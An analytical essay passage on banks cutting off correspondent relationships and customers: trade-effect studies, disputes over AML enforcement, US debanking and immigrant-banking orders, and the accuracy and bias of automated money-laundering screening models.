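Borchert and colleagues studied Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey from 2011 to 2020. They asked 23 respondent banks, mostly in face-to-face interviews with chief executives, when the banks had lost correspondents. They then mapped the banks' branches and matched them with the accounts of exporting firms in the same village, town or city.

The economists counted a place as affected once a bank with a branch there had lost a correspondent. They paired each exporter in an affected place with one in a place not yet affected. Both firms had to be in the same country and industry and have similar exports, assets and productivity. The economists then compared how the two firms' performance changed, a method known as difference-in-differences. If exports fell by 10% in both places, they would attribute none of the fall to the lost correspondent. The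 paired sample contained 23,751 firms, and the median firm had eight employees and sold about €106,000 a year abroad.

In the year of the loss, firms in affected places were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than similar firms elsewhere. After four years the gap was 35.2 points. Export revenue did not fall by a statistically significant amount at first, but after two years it was 53% lower than at the comparison firms. Higher domestic sales made up for only some of this, and total revenue was about 28% lower after four years. Employment was 3.3% lower after one year and 11.8% lower after four.

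Two of the economists gave newer estimates in a column republished by IPP Media as *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024). These estimates compare firms by whether their main bank lost a correspondent, rather than by location. Firms whose bank lost one were 5.2 percentage points less likely to export in the short term. After four years, they were 19.8 points less likely to export, and their export revenue was 57% lower. Smaller and younger firms suffered most, as did firms whose banks had few correspondents to begin with.

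The *Review of Financial Studies* has since accepted *Broken Relationships* for publication. In the accepted version, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues report that some firms closed altogether, but neither its abstract nor the column gives a number.

The 2023 paper also includes a rougher check on 17 countries in emerging Europe, comparing trade in the 12 months before and after the BNP Paribas fine. After allowing for earlier differences, export growth was 8 percentage points lower in countries that had lost many correspondent banks (19% on average) than in those that had lost few (7%), and import growth was 24 points lower. The 8-point difference is large because export growth had averaged 15% before the fine.

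### How far to trust the estimates

The size of the long-run effect is less certain than its direction. After four years, the estimated fall in a firm's chance of exporting is 35.2 percentage points when a bank in its town loses a correspondent, but 19.8 points when its own bank does. Some gap is expected because the two estimates link firms to banks differently, but one would expect the loss to hurt a firm more when it hits the firm's own bank. The town-based method includes more small firms, which may explain its larger figure. Simpler calculations in the 2023 paper, which average over all the years after a loss, give a fall of roughly 7 to 10 points.

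The method also assumes that the paired firms would have followed the same path if no correspondent had left. Using one of the paper's two main statistical techniques, the economists find no sign that the firms were diverging beforehand, but using the other they find small differences. They allow for the strength of local banks, and find that places that lost correspondents looked much like those that did not. They still cannot rule out trouble that struck a bank and its customers together. For example, a correspondent might drop a bank because it is badly run, and that bank might lend to exporters that are also badly run. Some of those exporters might have failed anyway, and the study could wrongly attribute their failure to the loss of the correspondent.

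Borchert and colleagues tested whether customers moved their orders from affected firms to unaffected ones in the same country, which would make the national loss smaller than the firms' losses suggest. They found that unaffected firms became slightly less likely to export as more of their industry was hit. They suggest that some foreign buyers moved all their purchases to other countries.

The comparison measures what happens after a bank loses a correspondent, whatever the correspondent's reason for leaving. A firm in Sarajevo loses its payment route to Chicago whether the New York bank feared a fine or wanted to put its capital to better use. The estimates can therefore be right even if AML rules had little to do with the exits. They come from four countries in emerging Europe, so applying them to Samoa or Tonga takes some guesswork.

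### The case against blaming AML rules

Nance, Tsingou and Kay wrote *Heat versus Light* (2021) for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. They accept that banks have cut ties with some regions and sectors, but doubt that anti-money-laundering enforcement was the main reason or that the damage was as widespread as predicted. *Blame Game* draws on the same research, so it mostly adds arguments rather than independent evidence.

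They first point out that the number of correspondents was already falling in 2011, before HSBC or BNP Paribas paid its fine. The IMF traces the retreat to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Regulators responded to the crisis by requiring banks to hold more capital and more cash-like assets, which made correspondent banking less attractive even to banks that weren't worried about money laundering. This is a good reason to doubt that the fines started the decline. But investigations begin long before fines, as Nance and Tsingou acknowledge, so banks may have expected penalties before they were imposed.

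Most of the large fines were also for misconduct other than weak AML checks. By the IMF's calculation, AML and terrorist-financing cases made up only 16% of banks' total misconduct costs. The largest penalties were often for sanctions violations, as BNP Paribas's was. Nance and Tsingou note that more recent figures, covering 2000 to 2021, give AML a larger share. The distinction matters more to someone reforming the law than to a correspondent, because a respondent's payment can break either set of rules and the correspondent can avoid both risks by closing the account.

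Banks paid these fines for misconduct, not honest mistakes. HSBC, for example, understaffed its compliance department, left suspicious transactions unreviewed and helped clients evade sanctions on Iran. Nance and colleagues point out that its fine was 0.07% of its assets and that its profits rose the following year. A careful correspondent bank should therefore have had little to fear. But the fine was about 12% of HSBC's profit for 2012, and a manager deciding whether to keep a small bank in Tonga as a customer will compare the possible penalty with what that one account earns.

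From 2011 to 2019, the number of payments through correspondent banks rose by about 45% and their value by 22%. The cost of sending a $200 remittance fell from about 9.5% in 2009 to 7.2% at the end of 2017. Nance and colleagues concede that payments might have grown faster if the correspondents had stayed. But the value of payments fell in 78 of 228 jurisdictions, including the Bahamas, Barbados and the Cayman Islands, and remittances to Latin America and the Caribbean became slightly more expensive in 2019.

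Nance and Tsingou go further and argue that large banks used the exits to gain political power. Banks could not credibly threaten to leave the world's richest markets over anti-money-laundering rules, but they could credibly threaten to leave small countries. Once banks began leaving, governments that had tightened the rules for decades started to discuss whether they had gone too far. The banks probably benefited from this change, but it is harder to show that they left in order to cause it, because closing a hundred unprofitable accounts for purely commercial reasons would have had the same effect on the debate.

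### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys have not established why correspondent banks left. In a World Bank survey that Nance and colleagues cite, 95% of large international banks named concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing as a reason for the decline, compared with 48% of government authorities and 19% of local and regional banks. Both latter groups put more weight on profitability. The large banks knew their own reasons best, but they had an interest in blaming regulation.

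Borchert and colleagues asked respondent banks a similar question in 2019 and got different answers. Of the 91 banks that replied, 32% said the main cause was correspondents leaving because of stricter AML enforcement. Another 37% said the relationship did not bring in enough business to justify the cost of extra checks. Only 3% blamed lower demand from their own customers.

The most popular answer, at 37%, combines profitability with the cost of compliance, while the World Bank's respondents could name them separately. This may explain part of the gap between the surveys. It also makes the combined answer hard to use as evidence for either side, because counting it towards the AML explanation raises that total to 69%, while counting it as a complaint about profits leaves AML with 32%.

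It may be impossible to say which cause was the main one. Suppose a correspondent earns $60,000 a year from a small respondent, spends $40,000 on checks and expects penalties of $5,000 a year on average. It makes $15,000 and keeps the account. New capital rules then cut its earnings by $10,000, and stricter enforcement adds $10,000 to the cost of checks. The account now loses $5,000 a year, so the bank closes it. Either change alone would have left a profit of $5,000. An executive at this bank could truthfully blame profitability, capital rules or AML enforcement. A respondent that brought in $500,000 a year would have kept its account, which suggests why small countries suffered most.

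So enforcement could have pushed many correspondents out even if, as the Treasury found, profitability is the primary factor. The trade study's estimates of the harm do not depend on the cause. They are also consistent with growth in world payments, because eight-person firms in Bosnia could lose most of their exports without noticeably changing the global total.

Nance and colleagues report that the number of correspondents fell from 2011, whereas Borchert and colleagues write in a footnote that it was stable until 2013. The footnote relies on a measure of how concentrated the business was on each route between two countries, which can stay flat while the number of banks falls. Nance and colleagues' direct count is therefore better evidence on this point. But Borchert and colleagues also say the fine accelerated a decline already under way, which is consistent with an earlier start.

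The two groups also disagree about how serious the problem is. Nance and colleagues regard the worst cases as outliers that should not drive AML reform, while the trade study finds large losses at ordinary exporters in four countries that few people would have called extreme cases. The trade study has better evidence on this point because it compares firms that lost a correspondent with firms that did not. The sceptics mostly rely on totals, which cannot show what would have happened if the banks had stayed.

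In the South Pacific, banks have had the most difficulty with dollar and euro accounts and less with Australian dollars. In the trade study's survey, the share of correspondents based in the United States and Germany fell from 73% in 2013 to 60% in 2019. This is roughly what one would expect if American enforcement contributed to the withdrawals, since dollar payments are the most exposed to it. But the large banks that handle dollars and euros were also rethinking their whole business after the financial crisis, so the pattern is consistent with both explanations.

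### When a correspondent is right to leave

Some respondent banks deserved to lose their accounts. Between 2011 and 2019, the value of payments through correspondent banks fell by 82% in Cyprus and 78% in Latvia. Nance and Tsingou think money-laundering and tax-evasion scandals probably explain these falls. If much of the lost business was criminal, the fall was partly a success. Correspondents also have reason to be cautious in Vanuatu, where the IMF reported concerns about the sale of citizenship, the offshore financial centre and weak anti-money-laundering controls.

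Some of the exports that disappeared in the trade study may have been false. Launderers often disguise a transfer as trade by inflating an invoice or issuing several for the same goods, and a firm that stopped doing this would look in the data like an exporter that had lost sales. This probably does not explain most of the drop, because employment also fell, and issuing false invoices takes few workers.

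Neither the trade study nor its critics estimate how much crime the exits prevented. Without that figure, nobody can complete the social sum from the first section, even where the cost to exporters is fairly clear. The sum is even harder to complete because some business moved to other banks. *Withdrawal of Correspondent Banks Slows Down European Emerging Markets*, from ZEW, reports that correspondents from Russia and Austria took on more of the business in the surveyed countries, and that payments often passed through longer and more expensive chains of banks. Criminals could use these chains too, and each additional bank is one step further from the customer.

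Borchert and colleagues want governments to insure exporters against lost payments in the short term, and respondents to improve their checks so that correspondents will take them back. They do not recommend weaker rules. In their column, two of them also propose central databases where a correspondent could verify a respondent's customers. The databases would lower c in the bank's sum, and perhaps p as well.

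In 2020, the central banks of the South Pacific began to explore a shared electronic system for identifying customers. In June 2022 they decided to prioritize separate national systems. A shared system would have spread the cost over more customers, and foreign correspondent banks would have had to learn to trust only one system. In the Caribbean, local banks gained scale by forming groups large enough to buy the assets that some international banks had left behind when they left the region.

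## US account closures under opposing government demands

If banks refuse customers to avoid punishment by supervisors, changing what supervisors punish should change whom banks refuse. The United States has been unintentionally testing this since August 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered supervisors to stop banks from turning customers away over their politics, religion or lawful business. In May 2026 he signed another order, which encourages banks to scrutinize immigrants more closely. On 5 June supervisors warned banks about accounts linked to people without permission to work. Four days later, a rule took effect that limits supervisors' power to make banks drop customers.

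### The order on fair banking

Executive Order 14331 requires federal supervisors to find banks whose past or present policies "require, encourage or otherwise influence" debanking on political, religious or business grounds, according to the law firm Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review*. The government argues that a lawful customer should not lose a bank because a bank employee or an official dislikes what the customer believes or sells. *The Debanking Minefield*, from the law firm Spencer Fane, adds that the Small Business Administration told lenders to review their past decisions and reinstate customers, and that the Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to the major payment networks.

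The order also led to the rule on "reputation risk", the risk that a customer will make the bank look bad. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed the rule in October 2025 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many others. The OCC (2025) said the proposal would bar supervisors from criticising a bank over reputation risk, and from encouraging it to close an account because of the customer's views or solely because the customer was in a lawful but politically disfavoured business.

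The rule restricts only supervisors. An examiner may no longer object that a tobacco seller is bad for a bank's image, but the bank's managers can still worry about a boycott. The rule also leaves the penalties for weak AML checks in place, so it does little for customers like the shopkeeper. The order is the closest thing to a penalty for wrongful refusal that American banks have faced, but it covers only certain reasons for refusing a customer, and a bank that drops someone to save money on checks may not be acting for any of those reasons.

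### What the OCC counted

The OCC's report on the nine largest national banks, published on 14 October 2026, covers January 2020 to September 2025. According to the agency's announcement, *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), staff reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and received about 420,000 pages of documents from the banks. These figures don't measure how many customers the banks refused. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports that the OCC acknowledged it could not comprehensively quantify debanking or its costs to customers.

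The main finding is that all nine banks had policies that "may have led" them to deny or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful business. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller, called the report "irrefutable evidence" that the banks had discriminated. The policies alone do not prove discrimination. In its preliminary findings of December 2025, the OCC counted a rule as a restriction even if it only required a more senior employee to approve the customer. Many of the restrictions also concerned financing, such as loans for new coal mines. A coal company that got its loan after an extra review would therefore have faced a restriction without being turned away.

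The individual cases are stronger evidence. In 2021 PNC declined a line of credit to a media company after employees objected to its conservative owners. One employee wrote that the owners' views were "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values". JPMorgan Chase repeatedly turned down a conservative retailer, and employees later altered internal records to remove references to its politics. Capital One declined both abortion-rights organisations and a gun-rights organisation. *OCC says nine largest US banks engaged in debanking practices* (Mullick, 2026) describes a bank-owned payment processor that closed the account of a merchant selling pro-Trump goods. In other cases the OCC did not establish that politics caused the refusal. For example, TD Bank had concerns about an anti-immigration charity's views, but the charity withdrew its loan application because it did not qualify.

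Bank of America's case is the most direct evidence on whether refusals follow the government's wishes. The bank tried to revive its relationship with a private prison company after Trump returned to office, although Brown reports that the underlying reputational risks had changed little. This suggests the bank was responding to a change in who held power. But the case involves only one customer, and Trump had returned to office months before signing the order, so it is poor evidence about the order itself. The OCC's review period ended about a month after the order, which left little time for any effect to appear in the report.

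The OCC's preliminary findings list nine kinds of business that banks had restricted, including Arctic oil, firearms, payday lending, adult entertainment and digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Money-transfer companies, aid charities and small foreign banks are not on the list. The OCC was looking for decisions based on politics and reputation, and most decisions to drop a Somali money-transfer company would not have fit that description. Of the nine, the restrictions on digital assets were the most like ordinary de-risking, because banks often cited financial crime as the reason.

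### The banks' case for refusing

Banks have attributed their restrictions to regulatory pressure, financial-crime concerns and risk management, according to a Reuters report that Mullick cites. The OCC accepts that AML rules can justify refusing a customer but warns that banks can also use them as a "pretext". JPMorgan agreed with the administration that years of scrutiny had made banks too cautious. Gould partly agrees with the banks. American Banker's *Gould focuses on OCC role in debanking fracas* reports that the OCC was examining whether its own supervision had led banks to overcorrect. Gould also told a banking conference that banks felt "between a rock and a hard place" on money laundering, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

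The banks can fairly complain that they are being judged in hindsight. The OCC removed reputation risk from its examination handbooks in 2025, so for most of the period it reviewed, its own examiners had been telling banks to consider that risk. A bank that refused a controversial customer in 2021 could have been doing roughly what its supervisor wanted. That does not excuse altering records, but it gives banks a reason to expect that a later government will punish them for what this one encourages. A cautious bank might then change its written policies but leave its decisions much as they were.

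Some consumer advocates criticise the reputation-risk rule. Public Citizen, for example, points to the collapse of Credit Suisse, which lost the trust of customers and investors after years of scandals. A bad reputation can ruin a bank, but the Swiss supervisor traced many of those scandals to failures in risk management and anti-money-laundering controls. American examiners can still criticise such failures directly. The example is a weaker reason for examiners to ask about a bank's coal or firearms customers, whose businesses are lawful.

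Letting a bank choose its borrowers is also defensible. A line of credit puts the bank's own money at risk, and a media company that PNC turns down may find another lender within a week. Losing a current account is usually more serious, because the customer needs one to receive wages and pay rent. Gould has said the government is not trying to force banks into activities where they have no competence, according to American Banker's *Gould says debanking crackdown will target big banks*. The OCC's figures do not separate loans from accounts, or customers who quickly found another bank from those who did not, so they show little about how much harm the refusals did.

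Some doubt that the investigation was neutral. After the preliminary findings, Davies (2025) wrote in *America's Debanking Witch Hunt Found No Evil* that regulators had turned up "not very much". The cases named in the final report are a partial rebuttal, and some involve liberal organisations, so the OCC did not look only for conservative victims. Experts interviewed for Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) still saw political motives in the report.

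The OCC announced no fines with the report, though Gould said further changes to supervision might follow. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which handles complaints about banks and lenders, then took action against the nine banks, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026).

### The order on immigrants' accounts

Executive Order 14406, of 19 May 2026, concerns customers who may lack permission to live or work in the United States. Much of it turns on the individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN), which the Treasury issues to people who must file tax returns but cannot get a Social Security number. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the order, explains its terms in NCLC's *Federal Attack on Immigrant Banking and Credit*. The order and the two statements that followed it differ in what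 they ask for:

| Document | What it asks for | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14406, 19 May | Agencies must issue an advisory and clarify the lending rules, propose stronger customer checks by 20 August, and consider stronger identification rules by 18 November | Banks have no new duties until agencies act |
| Joint advisory, 5 June | Banks should assess whether an ITIN, together with other signs, calls for closer checks | Banks may still accept ITINs, and no single warning sign is decisive |
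| CFPB statement, 8 June | Lenders should consider whether deportation could cut off the income of someone applying for a credit card or mortgage | The statement has no legal force and does not affect existing cards or mortgages |

FinCEN issued the advisory with the OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the supervisor of credit unions. The Federal Reserve did not join them, although the order had directed it to take part. FinCEN's November 2026 proposal on checking the owners of business customers covers immigration status and appears to be a late response to the August deadline.

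The government's first main argument is that lenders are supposed to check that borrowers can repay, and someone who is deported will probably lose their wages. The second is that employers and labour brokers who pay unauthorised workers may be breaking the law, and banks can see the payments. The order also mentions fraud, false identities and sanctions evasion, and raises doubts about the identity cards that foreign consulates issue.

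An ITIN does not reliably show whether someone may be deported. More than five million are active, and the holders include spouses of American citizens, foreign students and visiting professors. A bank that treated the number as a sign of unlawful status would wrongly flag many customers. The advisory's other warning signs include work in farming, construction, hotels or domestic service, and banks that relied on these would wrongly flag many more.

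NCLC also disputes the argument about repayment. It cites research in which ITIN holders were less likely to default than borrowers with Social Security numbers, and argues that any borrower is much more likely to lose a job than an unauthorised immigrant is to be deported. The default figures come from past loans, so they could understate future defaults if deportations increase sharply. But credit-card issuers need only consider whether an applicant can afford the minimum monthly payment, and the CFPB accepts that lenders without specific information need not predict whether someone's income will continue.

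### How a warning can close accounts

None of these documents directs a bank to close an account, but NCLC's main fear is that banks will withdraw from immigrant communities anyway to avoid scrutiny. This could happen if closer checks make an account unprofitable. Suppose a bank earns $150 a year on a hotel cleaner's account, spends $20 on compliance checks and expects $5 in penalties, for a profit of $125. If it spends another $140 a year on closer checks because she has an ITIN, it loses $15. She is no more likely to commit a crime than before, but a bank that cares only about money will close her account.

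Anti-discrimination law, by contrast, discourages banks from turning these customers away. A bank that refused all ITIN holders could face lawsuits under some state laws and under a federal civil-rights statute that protects non-citizens' right to make contracts. If it also refused them credit, it could face claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Suppose one in 10,000 refused customers sues and each case costs the bank $100,000. The expected legal cost of refusing the cleaner is then a one-time $10, while the bank saves $15 every year.

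Lawsuits may be rarer still, because a customer who gets no reason for a closure has trouble proving discrimination. Public enforcement also looks less likely now. In 2023 the CFPB and the Justice Department warned lenders against blanket refusals of non-citizens, but the government withdrew the warning in January 2026 without disputing its central point.

The 2025 order tells supervisors to prevent unfair refusals based on politics, religion or lawful business. It does not list immigration status, so it does not clearly protect the cleaner. The advisory also gives banks a compliance reason for closing accounts like hers. A bank that wanted to drop a Muslim charity worker with an ITIN because of his religion could cite the advisory instead, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason.

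### What complaints can show

Most of the numbers in this dispute come from complaints to the CFPB. Before a hearing in February 2025, Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee counted three years of them in Senate Banking Committee Minority Staff's *Analysis of CFPB consumer complaints related to debanking* (2025):

| Company | Complaints about closed accounts | Complaints about being unable to open one |
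|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 1,423 | 443 |
| Wells Fargo | 1,053 | 350 |
| Bank of America | 988 | 584 |
| Citigroup | 742 | 96 |
| Chime | 451 | 44 |
| All companies | 8,056 | 3,899 |

The staff concluded that big banks were mainly responsible and that the four largest drew more than half of all these complaints. Their figures show that the four drew 52% of complaints about closures, but just under half once refusals to open an account are included. The staff also did not adjust for the four banks' large number of customers. Chime, an online company that offers bank-like accounts, drew fewer complaints than any of the four but may have drawn more per customer.

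The staff also suggested that debanking could affect millions of people, because only a small fraction of those with a problem complain. That is possible, but the staff did not estimate the fraction. If two million people were affected, only about one in 170 of them complained.

Complaints are better evidence of how a closure affects the customer. Many people said they had received no explanation, and some waited 30 to 60 days for their own money. One Citibank customer expected to lose his home before the cheque arrived. These delays do harm even when the bank has good reason to close the account, and banks could avoid much of this harm while still closing the accounts of customers they distrust.

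The complaints are much weaker evidence of motive. In those the staff reproduced, one customer had lost an account over an unpaid balance of about $210, another after reporting charges he had not made, and another after a hacker got into the account. Banks may have closed some accounts because of evidence about the individual customer, and a few complainants may have been fraudsters. Most complainants had no way of knowing why the bank acted.

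The same problem affects a figure that opponents of the 2025 order often use. Reuters reported in August 2025 that 35 detailed complaints to the CFPB cited political bias. The low number is some evidence that banks were not closing ordinary people's accounts over politics on a large scale. But customers can only report bias they suspect. The OCC learned about PNC and JPMorgan from internal documents that the refused companies had probably never seen. A search of complaints would have missed such cases, and it would also have counted people who wrongly blamed politics for a closure.

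Complaint counts probably understate immigrants' problems with banks more than other customers'. Someone who fears deportation has reason not to send their name and address to a federal agency, even if the agency would never pass them on. People who hear that banks are rejecting ITIN holders may not apply at all, so they won't appear in any count of closures or refusals. Complaints could therefore stay flat even if the May order did drive immigrants out of banks.

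### Did the orders cause the closures?

*As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reported on 24 June that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their accounts "in recent months". The article charted complaints to the CFPB, and the experts in it believed that banks were responding to the administration's immigration policies.

This looks like a large increase. The Senate staff's figure averages about 224 complaints about closures a month, and at that rate 20,000 would take more than seven years. Either complaints rose sharply or the two counts include different things, such as closed credit cards in one and only deposit accounts in the other. The order against debanking could also have raised the number of complaints even if banks closed no more accounts than before. From August 2025 the president was publicly accusing banks of debanking people,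 and the OCC put instructions for reporting it on its consumer website, so more customers would have known the term and where to complain.

The dates also make it unlikely that the May order caused most of these closures. Berry's article appeared 36 days after the order and 19 days after the advisory. In the complaints Senate staff collected, customers who received notice had 21 or 30 days. A bank that read the advisory on 5 June and gave its ITIN holders 30 days' notice would not have closed their accounts until July. Some banks close accounts without notice, so a few closures could have followed the order directly, but "recent months" must include many that came before it.

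The experts' broader claim, that immigration policy as a whole was responsible, fits the dates better. Banks could see what the government wanted before an executive order, and the withdrawal of the lending warning in January was one early sign. But the broader claim is also harder to test, because a policy with no clear starting date can be used to explain a closure in almost any month.

A better test would use the banks' own records. If the advisory matters, the gap in closure rates between ITIN holders and similar customers with Social Security numbers should widen at the same bank after 5 June. Researchers could also check whether the gap widened less at banks supervised by the Federal Reserve, which did not sign the advisory, although FinCEN's warning applies to those banks too. The same records could show whether firearms dealers and other businesses on the OCC's list found it easier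 to get accounts after August 2025. A supervisor can obtain such records, as the OCC did when it collected the nine banks' documents on individual customer decisions for its review.

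## Automated money-laundering checks at banks

Banks handle too many payments for staff to read them all, so software usually picks which customers to question. Jalal Et-Talabi, a customer of the Dutch bank ING, made a €100 transfer to cover a loan to his brother and labelled it "100 euros cash Abdelhamid". A week later ING wrote to him under the Dutch money-laundering law. NL Times' *Customers sue ING Bank, allege racial profiling in anti-terror screening* reports that he recalled the main question being who Abdelhamid was, and that the lawyer for the customers suing ING said the bank had threatened to close accounts. In July 2024 the Netherlands' human rights institute ruled that ING had discriminated against him and one other customer over foreign names, according to Dutch News' *ING apologises for discriminatory impact of anti-fraud checks* (2025).

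Some banks are now adding machine learning and language models to these checks. This could reduce or increase the number of people like Et-Talabi whom banks turn away.

### From a payment to a closed account

Monitoring often starts with fixed rules, such as flagging any cash deposit above a set amount or any name that resembles one on a sanctions list. Privacy-Web's *ING discrimineert twee klanten door betalingen te blokkeren en controleren* traces the two ING cases to sanctions checks, in which algorithms search for suspicious features such as the names of people and places. Rules are easy to explain, but a rule based only on names makes no distinction between a €100 transfer between brothers and a €100,000 transfer between strangers.

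Machine learning replaces or supplements the rules with a score learned from past cases. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system for detecting money mules at OCBC, the Singapore bank where they work. Money mules are people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen money. The system weighs 280 facts about each customer, including age, the number of accounts and the balance between money coming in and going out.

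A score above a cut-off produces an alert, and an analyst then reviews the account. OCBC's model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, but the bank's analysts can investigate only about 100, so the cut-off has to be high. To help the analyst, a language model turns the ten facts that most affected the score into a short written explanation. The analyst then decides whether the customer is a money mule.

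If the bank is still suspicious after the review, it reports the case to a financial intelligence unit, a public office that passes the most serious cases to investigators. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Executive summary* (2026) of an audit of these checks, Dutch banks have to report at a lower threshold than banks elsewhere in Europe, but new EU rules will end this difference in 2027. A report does not establish guilt, and the bank decides separately whether to close the account.

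The court's full report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), illustrates that last step with an invented case modelled on real ones. A woman received €153 from relatives in 14 small payments. She told her bank that the money was for a sister's operation in Iraq, but she sent no documents, the bank could see no transfers to Iraq, and she stopped answering its questions. The bank closed her account because it could not control the risk of money laundering. It had some reason for doubt, but it had not shown that any of the €153 came from crime, and the sum was so small that closing the account would have prevented very little even if the bank's suspicion was correct.

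### What counts as amplification

Automation amplifies exclusion if, for the same amount of misuse prevented, it causes banks to refuse more legitimate people, more banks to refuse the same people, or banks to correct their errors less often. For example, a system amplifies exclusion if it wrongly refuses twice as many people without preventing any more misuse. If it also prevents twice as much misuse, it still does more harm in total, but it does not amplify exclusion in this sense.

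Automated checks could lead banks to turn away innocent people in several ways. Cheap software lets a bank check many more people. A model can learn to treat a customer's country or a newly opened account as a stand-in for criminal behaviour. Banks that rely on the same vendors or lists may all refuse the same person. A bank seldom learns that a customer it dropped was innocent, so its software can keep repeating the mistake. Customers will also struggle to challenge a score that nobody at the bank can explain.

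Automation could also reduce exclusion. Better models could produce fewer false positives, which are legitimate people or transactions that a check flags as suspect. They could also lower the cost of assessing each customer enough that banks no longer gain by dropping whole categories of customers.

### False alarms per million transactions

Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, compared three models on a public synthetic dataset. The dataset contains 5.08 million transactions over 18 days among about 515,000 accounts, and roughly one transaction in a thousand is illicit. Most academic work in this field uses synthetic data because real transactions are confidential.

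XGBoost, the simplest of the three, combines many small decision trees and treats each transaction as a row in a table. The other two, GNN-GIN and GNN-PNA, are graph neural networks, which also use the pattern of who pays whom. The researchers trained each model once on the original data and once with added data on each account's country, how much money it moved and how often.

Recall is the share of illicit transactions that a model flags, and precision is the share of flagged transactions that are illicit. F1 combines the two into one score between 0 and 1. The last two columns below apply each model's recall and precision to a million transactions, of which 1,000 are illicit:

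| Model | Added data | F1 | Recall | Precision | Illicit flagged | Lawful flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 0.15 | 27% | 11% | 270 | 2,180 |
| XGBoost | Yes | 0.19 | 27% | 14% | 270 | 1,660 |
| GNN-GIN | No | 0.20 | 28% | 15% | 280 | 1,590 |
| GNN-GIN | Yes | 0.42 | 45% | 39% | 450 | 700 |
| GNN-PNA | No | 0.56 | 51% | 62% | 510 | 310 |
| GNN-PNA | Yes | 0.58 | 56% | 60% | 560 | 370 |

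With the added data, XGBoost flags about six lawful transactions for every illicit one, while GNN-PNA flags two lawful ones for every three illicit. GNN-PNA also catches twice as many illicit transactions and flags fewer than a quarter as many lawful ones. Fixed rules may do worse than either model. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) cites research in which false alerts often made up more than 90 to 95% of all alerts from rule-based systems. At 95%, a bank would flag about 5,130 lawful transactions to catch 270 illicit ones, the number XGBoost catches.

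A bank may not be able to achieve the best of these results alone. Multerer and colleagues think XGBoost realistically indicates what one bank could achieve with its own data, and they suggest that the graph models' better results show the value of sharing data between banks. A bank can also use an improvement in accuracy to catch more criminals instead of wrongly flagging fewer customers. If supervisors punish it only for the criminals it misses, it has a reason to lower the cut-off and accept more false positives.

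OCBC's month of live use is better evidence because the customers were real. Under the bank's old rules, analysts confirmed money mules in 61% of 211 monthly alerts. With the new system, they confirmed them in 89% of 302. Confirmed cases rose from about 129 to 269 a month, while rejected alerts fell from about 82 to 33. If the analysts were usually right, the new system reduced false alerts rather than amplifying them.

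But the analysts saw the model's score and a written case against the customer before they decided, which could have made them more likely to confirm that the customer was a mule. The bank was evaluating its own system, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many customers lost their accounts or how many later proved innocent. If 5% of the customers confirmed as mules were innocent under both systems, the number of innocent people treated as mules would rise from about six a month to 13. This would not be amplification, because the number of real mules caught would also double, but seven more innocent people each month would have a serious problem.

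### Country as a proxy for crime

A model with few false positives overall can still concentrate them on one group. If it flags more transactions from one country than from the United States, customers in that country might use their accounts differently, or the model might be reacting to the country itself. Multerer and colleagues separate these effects by asking how the model would treat altered versions of the same data.

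Let F(x, y) be the share of transactions a model would flag if every sender's country were x and every account were as active as a statistical model predicts for country y. For a country a, compared with the United States, u:

direct effect = F(a, u) − F(u, u)

indirect effect = F(a, a) − F(a, u)

total effect = F(a, a) − F(u, u)

The direct effect comes from changing only the country label. The indirect effect comes from then changing the account's activity to match. For example, a model might flag 20 transactions in 10,000 when the label and activity are both American, 26 when only the label changes, and 30 when the activity changes too. The direct effect is then 6 in 10,000, the indirect effect is 4, and the total is 10.

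The researchers divide each effect by F(u, u), the rate at which the model flags transactions it treats as American. The rate they report is lowest for GNN-PNA, at 0.035, and rises to 0.093 for GNN-GIN and 0.248 for XGBoost. These figures must be percentages. If XGBoost had flagged a quarter of all transactions when only one in a thousand was illicit, its precision could not have reached 1%, let alone 14%.

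GNN-GIN gained most from the added data and depended most on the country label. Across the 21 countries compared with the United States, the label's direct effect on its flagging rate ranged from −79% to +590%. GNN-PNA gained little and depended on the label much less, with direct effects between −14% and +46%. For XGBoost, the median direct effect was close to zero, but differences in account activity raised the flagging rate by about half in the median country. The country names in this dataset are labels in a simulation, so none of these figures applies to a real country.

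GNN-GIN's largest direct effect was for a country with a simulated laundering rate of 0.45%, against about 0.1% in most others, so the label did carry some information about risk. Even there, more than 99.5% of transactions were lawful. Another country had the same laundering rate as the United States, but its label alone raised GNN-GIN's flagging rate by 171%. A difference in account activity cancelled most of that increase, but such errors may not always cancel out.

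The added data also cut GNN-GIN's false positives from about 1,590 to 700 per million, so innocent senders were, on average, less likely to be flagged. But it could harm a minority with the wrong label, who might face the same questions every time they send money. A bank that tracked only its total false positives would miss this.

There is also some reason to doubt GNN-PNA's good result. When the researchers relabelled every sender as American, 0.14% of the model's decisions changed. It flagged only 0.035% of transactions afterwards, so most of the changes must have been flags that disappeared. A few decisions changed even for senders who were already American, so some of the changes may have occurred because relabelling also shifts the scale of the model's other inputs. But the average effects may understate how much individual decisions depended on the label.

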